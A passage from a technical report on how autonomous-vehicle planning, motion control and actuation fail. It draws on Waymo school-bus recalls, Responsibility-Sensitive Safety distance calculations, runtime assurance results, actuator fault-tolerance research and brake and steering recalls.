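Simulation only partly solves this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one planner's accident rate almost perfectly. The developers then install a new planner, which once in 100 million cases does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator does not model that confusion, it will miss these crashes, even though it was accurate for the old planner.

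### Missing rules and wrong priorities

A planner without a rule for school buses may treat a bus with its stop arm out like any other stopped vehicle and drive around it. FMEA would probably miss this, since the software meets its specification. STPA might reveal it, but only if the analyst knows that the law requires drivers to stop. A Level 5 developer needs to know the traffic rules of every place where people drive, not just those of the few cities where a Level 4 service might operate.

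A planner can also have the right rules but rank them wrongly. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo robotaxi approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and students were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi stopped, then steered around the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it and drove down its left side.

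Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, sets out the cause of this kind of behaviour:

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus.
2. While it waited, the software judged that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature meant to keep the car from obstructing such vehicles made it move off.
4. The car passed the bus before the driver had switched off the lights or pulled in the stop arm.

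The feature in step 3 existed before the software release of 20 August 2025, but it caused trouble only after that release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The new prediction method classified the car as obstructing a bus more often, which exposed a wrong ranking in the driving strategy. A test of prediction accuracy alone could have missed the problem, because the harm came from how the next function used the result.

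Waymo corrected the ranking so that remaining stopped for a school bus takes priority over moving out of its way. The company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour.

In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Tanya Topka noted that the Austin school district had documented 19 such incidents and had asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. According to The Robot Report, the district said five of these happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

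NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes another incident, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus coming the other way, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

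In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy for school bus violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the…* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

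The fix may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and nearly twelve months passed between the update and the query. If the monthly rate had fallen by four-fifths, slightly more than half of the incidents would still have come after the update. The five early repeats in Austin are more worrying, because they came so soon after Waymo's assurance. Waymo's count of citations is weak evidence that the fix worked, since a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket.

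The public record suggests that planning was at fault in the incidents before the update, but it does not show which layer was at fault in most of the later ones. In the January case, the car's question suggests that its software had not determined whether the signals were active, which would be a sensing problem. The human's wrong answer then removed the planner's reason to wait. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes of the other incidents after the update.

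Waymo's 2026 flooded-road recall is similarly hard to classify. Slowing without stopping looks like a planning error, but NHTSA's report describes the lane as "potentially untraversable", so the sensors may not have been able to measure how deep the water was. If so, the planner had to choose a speed without a depth measurement.

### Plans with no way out, and late plans

A planned trajectory covers only the next few seconds, so it can be free of collisions and still leave the car where no safe plan exists. If a planner plans 4 seconds ahead at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), its trajectory covers 80 metres. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car can stop in 25 metres. On ice, where it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres. Every plan passes its collision check until a stationary lorry is 80 metres away, and by then the car will hit the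 lorry at about 32 km/h even if it brakes immediately.

Overtaking on a two-lane road can similarly trap a car in the oncoming lane if the gap ahead of the slower vehicle closes and the vehicle behind fills the space the overtaking car left.

A planner can avoid such traps by accepting a new trajectory only if it includes a safe way to stop from its last point, and by keeping the previous trajectory until a new one passes this check. If the next plan fails or never arrives, the car can still carry out the stop it already has. Other road users may block this stop too, so the planner needs limits on what they might do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a method by Althoff and colleagues that calculates the whole area each road user could reach, excluding behaviour that would make that road user solely responsible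 for a crash. The method guarantees that the car will not cause a collision, but only for the next one or two seconds.

A planner can also fail by producing its plan too late. If it compares every pair of road users to see how they might affect each other, it must check 45 pairs for 10 road users and 780 pairs for 40. If 45 pairs take 20 milliseconds, 780 take about 350, and a car at 10 metres per second travels 3.5 metres before the new plan is ready. The plan may then start from a place the car has already left. The longest delays come in crowded streets, where there is least room for error, so timing tests on quiet roads are of little use.

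Engineers can use FMEA and STPA to identify the risk of a late trajectory, but not to calculate the delay. They have to measure the delay across the complete chain from sensing to actuation, using the vehicle's own computer and as many road users as the vehicle will ever meet. Level 5 sets no upper limit on that number except what human drivers can cope with.

### How much room to leave

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to replace case-by-case judgement with rules that engineers can prove things about. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical reading of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules:

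1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. The worst case is that the car in front brakes hard without warning, while the car behind is still speeding up and takes a moment to respond:

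d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ (rho) | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
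| a_max,accel | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | Braking that the rear car will at least achieve after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| a_max,brake | Hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The expression max{0, …} means that a negative result counts as zero. With these values:

- During the response time the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
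- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
- The gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about 40.4 metres.

Suppose sensing reports the front car's speed as 25 m/s when it is 20 m/s. The last term grows from 25 metres to 39.1 metres, so the planner correctly applies the rule but allows a gap of only 26.3 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only what the rule requires, the rear car hits the front car at about 38 km/h. It would have to brake at about 5.4 m/s² to stop in time. An analysis of the planner alone would miss this fault, because the error is in the speed it receives.

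The vehicle could catch this error by comparing measurements. If the front car were really 5 m/s faster, the gap would grow by 5 metres every second. If the gap stays constant, one of the measurements is wrong.

A car that obeys the rule will never hit the car in front from behind, provided the assumptions hold. The proof uses induction to show that each safe period leads to another. The car begins with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes too short, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for this worst case, so no collision can happen in the meantime. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies again.

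RSS has similar rules for oncoming cars and for sideways distance. Each rule limits what the car may do in relation to one other road user. The car obeys the strictest limit, so 40 road users require 40 checks rather than one for each of the 780 pairs among them. But where routes cross, as at a junction, two limits can contradict each other, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add definitions for right of way.

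The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than a_max,brake or rolls backwards, and that the rear car responds within ρ seconds, accelerates no harder than the limit and then brakes at a_min,brake or harder. The formula's inputs must be correct, and a_min,brake must be smaller than a_max,brake. For example, a rear car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 9 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, as does a front car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s². With no response time, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, although the faster car would hit the slower one at once. This matters because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher a_min,brake for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than most human drivers.

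### Objections to the rule

The most practical objection is that the car lacks reliable values for calculating the safe gap. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that road and vehicle conditions vary so much that it is hard to guarantee safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. If a wet road and worn tyres cut the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows from 40.4 to 58.8 metres. The smaller gap would be unsafe in the wet, but always keeping the larger one would waste road space in dry weather.

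Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this. They proposed different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and wanted regulators to set them. They also accepted that every value involves a trade-off. A car that allows for the one ahead stopping instantly must treat every moving car as stationary, which in the example means a gap of 65.4 metres. Even if regulators set the values, the car must still determine which set applies. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* treats this as a separate uncertainty, since the car may have selected values for the wrong conditions.

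Sensing errors are another difficulty, as the 26.3-metre gap shows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate them. A shared cause of failure, such as fog, weakens that claim. Other researchers have tried to build sensing uncertainty into the rule itself. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites one such proposal, PURSS.

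Other critics have looked at the logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original rules are equations of motion, not statements in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences systematically. It restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses the objection by restating the model for a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, and proving that the rules for speed and following distance prevent collisions. The proof carries over to program code derived from the model. It removes doubt about the reasoning but still depends on the same assumptions about brakes, tyres and other drivers.

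RSS may also offer less protection than people expect, because it is meant to keep the car from causing a crash, not to prevent every crash it could be involved in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend this limit with the example of a car boxed in on a motorway, which can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. A car could avoid such positions only by not driving. The argument is sound on this point, and the fifth rule adds a duty to evade when others misbehave. But a car can keep every RSS distance and still break the law by passing a school bus that looks empty, so RSS cannot replace a complete set of traffic rules.

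The engineers' association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. For a set of common scenarios, the standard lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a developer's safety model has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not require developers to use RSS or set the values they must assume. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard, one assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and the other assuming 10. In the worked example, the first would accept a gap of 32.0 metres and the second would require 45.4.

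### Commands that are safe but wrong

A planner can avoid every collision and still send the car to the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this problem in a simple highway simulator. "Runtime assurance" means that a separate monitor checks commands while the vehicle is driving and replaces those it rejects. In their simulation, the car had to visit required checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal before it used up a fuel budget. They injected three types of fault into the high-level commands:

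- A checkpoint fault made the car reach a checkpoint late or skip it.
- A restricted-zone fault steered the car close to a forbidden area or through it.
- A future-infeasibility fault wasted so much of the budget that the car could no longer finish.

Their monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if any step breaks a limit on driving safety, such as the time to a collision, or makes the mission impossible. The car then falls back on following its lane at a lower speed. Tsai and Hariri compared this monitor with five other set-ups, each in 108 runs with faults:

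| Set-up | Successful missions | Runs in which it detected the mission fault | Average number of fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks the mission's present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Looks ahead, but only for driving safety | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, which switches to a simpler controller when driving becomes unsafe | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
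| New monitor, looking ahead for safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The three set-ups that check only driving safety could not detect mission faults, because they have no information about checkpoints, zones or budget. Their zero detections confirm that the faults were of the intended kind, but are little indication of how good those methods are. The monitor that checks only the present state is a more informative comparison. It detected faults in 41 per cent of runs and intervened often, but the success rate was no better than with no monitor, because it usually acted too late.

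How far ahead the monitor looked made a similar difference. It succeeded in 52 per cent of runs with one step, 72 per cent with four and 73 per cent with eight. Tsai and Hariri also tried a learned driving policy as the source of commands, in 36 runs per set-up. The new monitor raised the policy's success rate from 28 to 75 per cent.

The margin of error for the main results is about 8 or 9 percentage points either way, so the improvement is clear within this benchmark. However, the runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they may resemble each other more than 108 separate trips would. The test of false alarms was smaller still, apparently with about six runs per setting, judging by its success rates, which are all multiples of one-sixth. In that test, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of good commands, depending on how far it looked ahead.

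In a Level 5 vehicle, which chooses its own route, missing a checkpoint would delay the passenger, but entering a restricted area could be dangerous, for example if the area were a motorway lane with people working in it. In simulation, the monitor cut the share of runs that entered restricted areas from 31 to 15 per cent, but the simulator gave it the boundaries of every such area. On the road, the monitor would depend on the map and the environment model, so it could not keep the vehicle out of a closed lane that was missing from both.

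Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs in which their monitor failed. In all 30, the fallback activated but could not save the mission, and 21 involved dense traffic. They conclude that the car needs a stronger recovery method and the ability to replan its mission. But driving safety also failed in 24 of the runs, and in 9 the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all, so better replanning would not always have been enough.

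## How can motion control and actuation fail?

A vehicle with an accurate environment model and a safe plan can still crash if its steering, brakes or drive do not execute the plan correctly. They may respond too weakly, too late, or when they should not. In an ordinary car, the driver can often compensate by pressing the pedal harder or turning the wheel with more force, and recent recalls show how much production cars still depend on the driver to do this.

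### From a trajectory to tyre forces

Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer (2016), in *Safety Goals and Functional Safety Requirements for Actuation Systems of Automated Vehicles*, describe the control path from trajectory to tyres as a set of nested control loops, including trajectory following.

1. The vehicle dynamics controller compares the trajectory with the car's measured motion. It then sets a target torque for each wheel and a target steering angle.
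2. A controller at each wheel turns the target torque into brake and drive requests, and keeps the wheel from locking or spinning.
3. The steering, brake and drive controllers operate the actuators.
4. The tyres turn torque and steering angle into forces on the road, and the car moves.
5. Sensors measure the rotation of the wheels and the motion of the car. Motion estimation combines the measurements and feeds them back to the controllers.

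Grip limits what the actuators can achieve. A 1,500 kg car needs 12,000 newtons of tyre force to brake at 8 m/s². If a wet road allows only 9,000 newtons, extra brake torque locks the wheels instead of slowing the car faster. Braking and cornering share the available grip. On a road that allows 8 m/s² in total, a car braking at the full 8 m/s² has no grip left for cornering, while a car braking at 6.4 m/s² can corner at up to 4.8 m/s² (6.4² + 4.8² = 8²).

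The feedback to the controller can also fail. If all four wheels lock on ice, the wheel-speed sensors read zero while the car is still sliding. A controller that relied on these sensors alone would treat the car as stationary, so motion estimation also needs inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation directly.

### The cost of weak or late braking

A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), braking at 8 m/s² takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. At half that deceleration it takes 50 metres. Each 100 milliseconds of delay before the brakes act adds 2 metres.

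| Deceleration | Delay | Stopping distance | Speed 25 metres after the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | None | 25 m | 0 |
| 8 m/s² | 100 ms | 27 m | 20 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 300 ms | 31 m | 35 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | None | 50 m | 51 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 300 ms | 56 m | 57 km/h |

The last column gives the car's speed at the point where a car without the fault would have stopped. With half the braking force, the car loses only half its kinetic energy over that distance, so it still has 71 per cent of its initial speed. A braking delay of a tenth of a second can turn a stop just short of an obstacle into a 20 km/h collision.

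When a car brakes gently, its spare braking capacity can compensate for a weak brake and hide the fault, as in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example. An emergency stop uses all of the car's braking capacity, so none is left to compensate.

### How actuators degrade

Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications on controlling a car after an actuator or tyre has degraded. He sorted the degradations into nine categories:

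- for tyres, a blowout;
- for brakes and drive, no torque, a reduced range of torque, unintended torque, or a wheel that locks or spins;
- for steering, a reduced range of angles, a reduced rate of turning, an unintended angle, or no steering torque.

Many researchers describe the actuator faults with one equation:

delivered = ε × requested + offset

Here ε (epsilon) is the actuator's remaining effectiveness, from 0 to 1. If a controller requests 1,000 newton-metres from a brake with ε = 0.5 and no offset, it gets 500. It can compensate by requesting 2,000, provided the brake has that much range. A brake stuck at 300 newton-metres has ε = 0 and an offset of 300, so requests have no effect and the other wheels have to counteract it.

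Research has concentrated on the simpler faults. Stolte counted 66 publications on brakes or drives that deliver no torque and 54 on those with a reduced torque range, but only six on locked or spinning wheels. A locked wheel is harder to handle than a brake that delivers no torque, because it drags on the car and loses most of its sideways grip.

A working actuator can also carry out a bad command, as when a TuSimple truck swerved on an outdated steering command. Tests that check only whether the steering reaches the requested angle will not detect such a failure.

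### Twenty safety goals in ten pairs

Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer applied STPA to the control loops. They based the control structure on MOBILE, a Braunschweig research vehicle that can steer, drive and brake each wheel separately. Engineers can merge or omit actuators in the structure to represent an ordinary car. The hazard is that the vehicle does not follow its intended trajectory, which can lead to a collision with other road users or stationary objects.

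They identified ten kinds of control action below the trajectory level and listed 41 ways in which these could be unsafe. From these they derived 20 safety goals, two for each kind of action. The first is that the controller must act when required, and the second is that it must act only when required. "Required" covers timing, so braking too late violates the first goal. The table lists the ten actions, with invented examples of what happens when the vehicle violates each goal.

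| Controller | Action | Not done when required | Done when not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Set new wheel torque | The car keeps its speed towards a queue | The car slows on an empty road |
| Vehicle dynamics | Set new steering angle | The car runs straight on at a bend | The car leaves its lane |
| Wheel | Change target brake torque | One wheel brakes too little, and the car pulls to the other side | One wheel drags on a straight road |
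| Wheel | Change target drive torque | The car fails to clear a junction | The car surges towards the car ahead |
| Wheel | Anti-lock control | The wheels lock, and the car cannot steer | The brakes release on a dry road |
| Wheel | Anti-spin control | The driven wheels spin on snow | The car loses drive while merging |
| Drive | Apply drive torque | The car stops on a level crossing | The car creeps into a pedestrian crossing |
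| Brake | Engage the brake | The car does not stop | The car stops in front of a lorry |
| Steering | Change the angle | The wheels stay straight at a bend | The car swerves |
| Steering | Hold the angle | A pothole knocks the wheels off course | The car keeps turning after the bend |

The two goals in a pair can conflict. A monitor that switches off the brake motor at the first sign of a fault makes unwanted braking less likely but failure to brake more likely. Engineers therefore have to assess every shutdown against both goals.

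The paired goals also overlap, so the 20 goals do not provide 20 independent protections. For example, a steering controller that holds its angle when it should change it violates both "change when required" and "hold only when required".

For comparison, the paper cites preliminary results from aFAS, a project to build an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on German motorway hard shoulders. Its hazard analysis also gave two goals for braking, but for steering it required only that the vehicle avoid unwanted movements. The vehicle travels at no more than 10 km/h, so it can stop if its steering does not respond. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop. If its steering freezes straight ahead at the start of a bend with a 300-metre radius, it ends up about 5 metres off its intended path, which is more than a lane's width. A Level 5 car therefore also needs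 a safety goal that its steering responds when commanded.

The analysis assumes that the trajectory is correct, which is reasonable for a study of actuators, but the authors acknowledge that an analysis of the entire vehicle could not make this assumption. It assigns no ASIL because the rating depends on the vehicle's functions and driving situations. The authors found no comparable analysis to check theirs against, so they could not establish that the goals were complete or the requirements suitable, and some of the measures may be excessive.

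The goals also lack numerical limits. An engineer cannot test "change the steering angle when required" without knowing how many centimetres the car may stray off course or how many milliseconds late it may steer.

### What the parts must do

The authors went through the control structure again, looking for causes of each failure, and wrote requirements for each kind of part:

- **Sensors** must deliver accurate data on time and report their own condition. The system must notice when a sensor's data are missing or inadequate, and compensate.
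- **Controllers** need an accurate model of what they control, and algorithms that tolerate errors in that model. They must finish each calculation on time, with little variation from one cycle to the next.
- **Brakes, drives, steering, wheels and suspension** need monitoring for wear and damage as well as for electrical faults. An unusual noise from the suspension, for example, may mean that a linkage is loose.
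- **Every powered part** needs a continuous and sufficient supply.

Each part must report its degradation to the controller above it. If a worn brake can deliver only half its torque, the wheel controller must receive that information, and so must the vehicle dynamics controller, which can shift braking to other wheels.

The power requirement is brief but important, because two steering motors on one supply both stop when that supply fails. If the brakes use the same supply, the car loses braking as a fallback at the same moment.

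The most expensive requirement is that the controllers, steering, brakes and drives be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. According to Stolte's survey, duplicate actuators add cost and weight and take up space, so researchers look for ways to use the actuators a car already has.

### Using one actuator in place of another

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three terms that engineers often confuse. After a fault, a fail-operational system keeps its full required performance, a fail-degraded system keeps working at reduced performance, and a fail-safe system stops working but remains in a safe state. Other authors use "fail-operational" more loosely, to include reduced performance.

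Their example is steer-by-wire, in which the steering has no mechanical link to a steering wheel. Two motors move the same steering rack, and a motor that fails neither drives the rack nor blocks it. If the other motor can provide all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational, although the failed motor is only fail-safe. If the other motor can provide only 60 per cent, but that is still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

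Each label applies only to particular faults. If the first motor jams instead of losing torque, it can block the rack, and the second motor may be useless. The example also assumes that the control unit for both motors is fail-operational. With an ordinary control unit, a single failure could stop both motors.

Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer allow engineers to relax a fail-operational requirement to a fail-safe one if they can prove that other actuators can compensate for the failure in every case. They cite Hörwick's proposal to use the brakes as support when steering is lost. Braking the left wheels more than the right turns the car left.

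Suppose the car brakes its left wheels with 3,000 newtons more force than its right, and the tyres are 0.8 metres from its centre line. This produces a turning moment of 2,400 newton-metres. It also slows a 1,500 kg car by 2 m/s², so a car steering this way loses speed through a long bend unless the drive compensates. How tightly the car turns depends partly on whether the failed steering has fixed the front wheels at one angle or left them free to swivel.

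It is difficult to prove that steering by differential braking works "in any case", because the car cannot steer well and stop quickly at the same time. To turn as sharply as possible, it must brake fully on one side and release the brakes on the other. This cuts its deceleration from 8 to about 4 m/s² and doubles its stopping distance to 50 metres at a speed of 20 m/s. The developer of a Level 4 shuttle might complete the proof for a route with gentle bends and low speeds, but a Level 5 developer has to include mountain hairpins and icy slopes. Differential braking is therefore more convincing as support for a second steering motor than as a replacement for one.

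Truck News' *ZF supplying redundant steering system to autonomous truck maker Kodiak AI* (2025) reports that ZF has developed a duplicate steering system for Kodiak's autonomous trucks. The announcement is evidence of demand for redundancy, but it does not show how often the second channel works when the first one fails.

### Recalls that put the driver back in the loop

Most recent road evidence comes from cars with a human driver and electrically assisted brakes and steering, so it applies only indirectly to by-wire systems. It still shows how protective mechanisms and shared software can disable actuators.

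NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025), which Ford submitted, covers 312,120 pickups and SUVs with an electric brake booster, a motor that adds to the driver's push on the pedal. When the supply voltage drops and recovers, the current can briefly exceed the booster monitor's limit. The monitor then shuts down the motor, which stays off until the driver switches off the vehicle and the module goes through a sleep cycle. The voltage disturbances are normal, though infrequent, so the problem was the monitor's response. Ford knew of 37 warranty claims and one alleged low-speed crash, and estimated that 1 per cent of the vehicles had the defect.

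The booster can also shut down while a driver-assistance feature is braking. NHTSA's *Loss of Power Brake Assist* (2025), a letter to Ford, warns that the vehicle may not then brake as expected. The remedy was new software that keeps the booster working through the disturbance. Ford had repaired 92 per cent of the vehicles by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026).

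NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* (2025) describes a smaller Ford recall in December 2025, covering 679 vehicles in which variations in a chip could wrongly trigger the brake booster's fail-safe mode. In that mode, the front brakes work without the booster, and the electric parking brakes partly compensate by helping to slow the rear wheels. This fallback is sensible for a car with a driver, but the front brakes still depend on the force the driver applies to the pedal.

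In both cases, Ford concluded that a vehicle without its booster still met the federal safety standards Ford had checked, including those on failed brake power units. A car can therefore meet these standards even if a person has to press the brake pedal harder after the booster fails. A Level 5 car has to generate that extra force itself, so its developer cannot cite such compliance as evidence that the car can stop after the same fault.

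In June 2025, Volvo recalled 11,469 plug-in hybrid and electric cars because pressing the brake pedal could produce no brake pressure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), this could happen after the car had coasted downhill for at least 90 seconds in a regenerative braking mode without the driver touching the brake pedal. Drivers got no advance warning. Volvo had received three reports of related accidents, none with injuries.

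The fault came from an over-the-air update meant to repair the rear-view camera, according to NHTSA's warning to owners. Volvo released the faulty brake software on 25 April, received the first report of the symptom on 13 May and reproduced the fault on 11 June.

The defect also affected the car's brake-support functions, so the driver's braking request and the automated one failed together. A Level 5 car with two brake channels would have the same weakness if both ran this software. The backup channel needs different software or a simple hardware path. Engineers also have to repeat the brake tests after each update, even one that seems to affect only a camera.

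Steering has similar problems. *Honda recalls more than 635,000 vehicles over steering defect* (Miller, 2026) reports one injury and a software defect that can cut power steering. Tesla recalled 376,241 cars for loss of steering assistance, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026). CBT News reports that excess voltage could stress parts of the assist motor's electronics, and that drivers lost the assistance when the car came to a stop. Without assistance, the steering wheel is heavy for a person to turn, but a driverless car that steers only with the assist motor can't steer at all.

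### Why the planner has to know

Motion control cannot always detect a weak brake in time. If a car brakes no harder than 2 m/s² all day, its normal feedback will not reveal that its brakes can now reach only 4 m/s². The loss then becomes apparent only in an emergency, after the planner has chosen a speed that assumes 8 m/s². The car therefore needs monitoring or self-tests that detect the loss beforehand, and it must send the new limit to the planner.

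With that message, the planner can slow the car from 72 to 51 km/h. The trip then takes longer, but the car can again stop in 25 metres, which keeps the fault from causing a crash.

The planner also needs to distinguish a loss of braking from a loss of grip. A brake fault that halves deceleration leaves cornering largely intact, whereas ice reduces both. If the brakes are faulty and the road is icy, the lower of the two limits sets the car's maximum deceleration. On ice that allows 2 m/s², for example, brakes limited to 4 m/s² can slow the car as quickly as fully working ones.

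*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), also from Braunschweig, describes a predictor that gives the planner this kind of information for steering. The team ran 33,300 simulations of MOBILE on road shapes from Braunschweig's ring road, with healthy and degraded actuators, and trained a small neural network to predict how far the car would stray sideways from its path. The network gives a range that should contain the true deviation 90 per cent of the time.

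In the example, a car travelling at 50 km/h must either change lanes around an obstacle or stop. It has about 75 centimetres of room on each side, and the planner rejects any manoeuvre with a predicted deviation of 67.5 centimetres or more. The columns for damaged steering cover a severe case, in which one wheel keeps only 8 per cent of its steering range.

| Limit on sideways acceleration | Healthy: simulated deviation | Healthy: predicted upper limit | Damaged: simulated deviation | Damaged: predicted upper limit |
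|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 0.19 m | 0.23 m | 0.26 m | 0.45 m |
| 3.0 m/s² | 0.21 m | 0.25 m | 0.29 m | 0.49 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 0.23 m | 0.28 m | 0.32 m | 0.49 m |
| 4.0 m/s² | 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 0.35 m | 0.56 m |
| 4.5 m/s² | 0.27 m | 0.32 m | 0.68 m | 0.87 m |

The damaged car can still change lanes, but not at the sharpest setting. The simulated deviation at that setting reached the limit at which the researchers stopped the run, so the full deviation could have been larger. A planner without information about the damage might choose that setting because it is safe for an undamaged car. If every option fails the check, the car stops in its lane.

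An average success rate can be misleading for motion control, as it can for a detector. With standard calibration, the predicted range contained the true deviation in 90.8 per cent of all test cases, but in only 84.8 per cent of those on more sharply curved roads. Calibrating the two groups of roads separately raised the rate on the more sharply curved roads to 90.8 per cent. About one case in ten still falls outside the range, though some of these cases are harmless because the car strays less than predicted.

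Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor must be tested in real driving before anyone can rely on it there, and that its statistical guarantee does not extend to conditions unlike those in its data. The data cover speeds of 30 to 50 km/h on one city's roads. The predictor also needs a correct diagnosis of each damaged actuator. A Level 5 car would need such predictions for motorways, gravel and snow as well, and for combinations of faults that its developers never simulated.

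## How can the vehicle fail when every layer works as designed?

A vehicle can crash when each layer follows its own specification but the specifications are incompatible. Safety engineers call this a component interaction accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The car logged no sensor or system failure on that trip.

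Interaction failures differ from errors that spread down the chain because each message may be right by the standards of the team that designed it, so neither team has an error to report. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) calls an error "primary" if it comes from a module's own performance, and "propagated" if a bad input from upstream triggers it. For example, an error is propagated when a wrong speed makes a correct following-distance rule accept too short a gap.

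### Five kinds of unsafe link

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The receiver acts on information that was right when the sender produced it | Motion control follows a trajectory from before a cyclist changed direction |
| Lost uncertainty | The sender passes on an estimate without its margin of error | The planner treats a rough distance as exact |
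| Two meanings | Sender and receiver interpret the same field differently | Sensing records when it sent a message, and the planner reads this as the time of measurement |
| A case that nobody handles | Each team leaves the case to the other | The map team leaves short-term roadworks to the sensors, and the sensing team leaves them to the map |
| A filter that hides danger | One layer removes data that the next layer needs | Sensing drops stationary objects beside the road to reduce phantoms, including a child at the kerb |

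An unsafe plan can look acceptable if the uncertainty in a sensor estimate is not passed to the planner. Suppose the sensing system estimates that a pedestrian is 1 metre from the car's planned path, with a standard error of 0.5 metres, and the planner requires 0.6 metres of clearance. A planner that receives only the estimate accepts the path. If it also received the standard error and assumed normally distributed errors, it could calculate a 21 per cent chance that the true clearance is less than 0.6 metres.

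Engineers can prevent many of these failures by specifying a unit, reference time, margin of error and separate "not known" value for each field. Filters are harder to specify because engineers have to foresee what the next layer will need.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug of this kind in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. To avoid excessive caution, a filter in the prediction module assumed that nearby vehicles would keep to their lanes. The filter's condition was too broad, so it also removed valid, high-confidence paths. In one scenario, the vehicle ahead was almost stationary, but the module selected a predicted path for it that seemed to block overtaking. Given this prediction, the planner reasonably kept the automated vehicle behind it.

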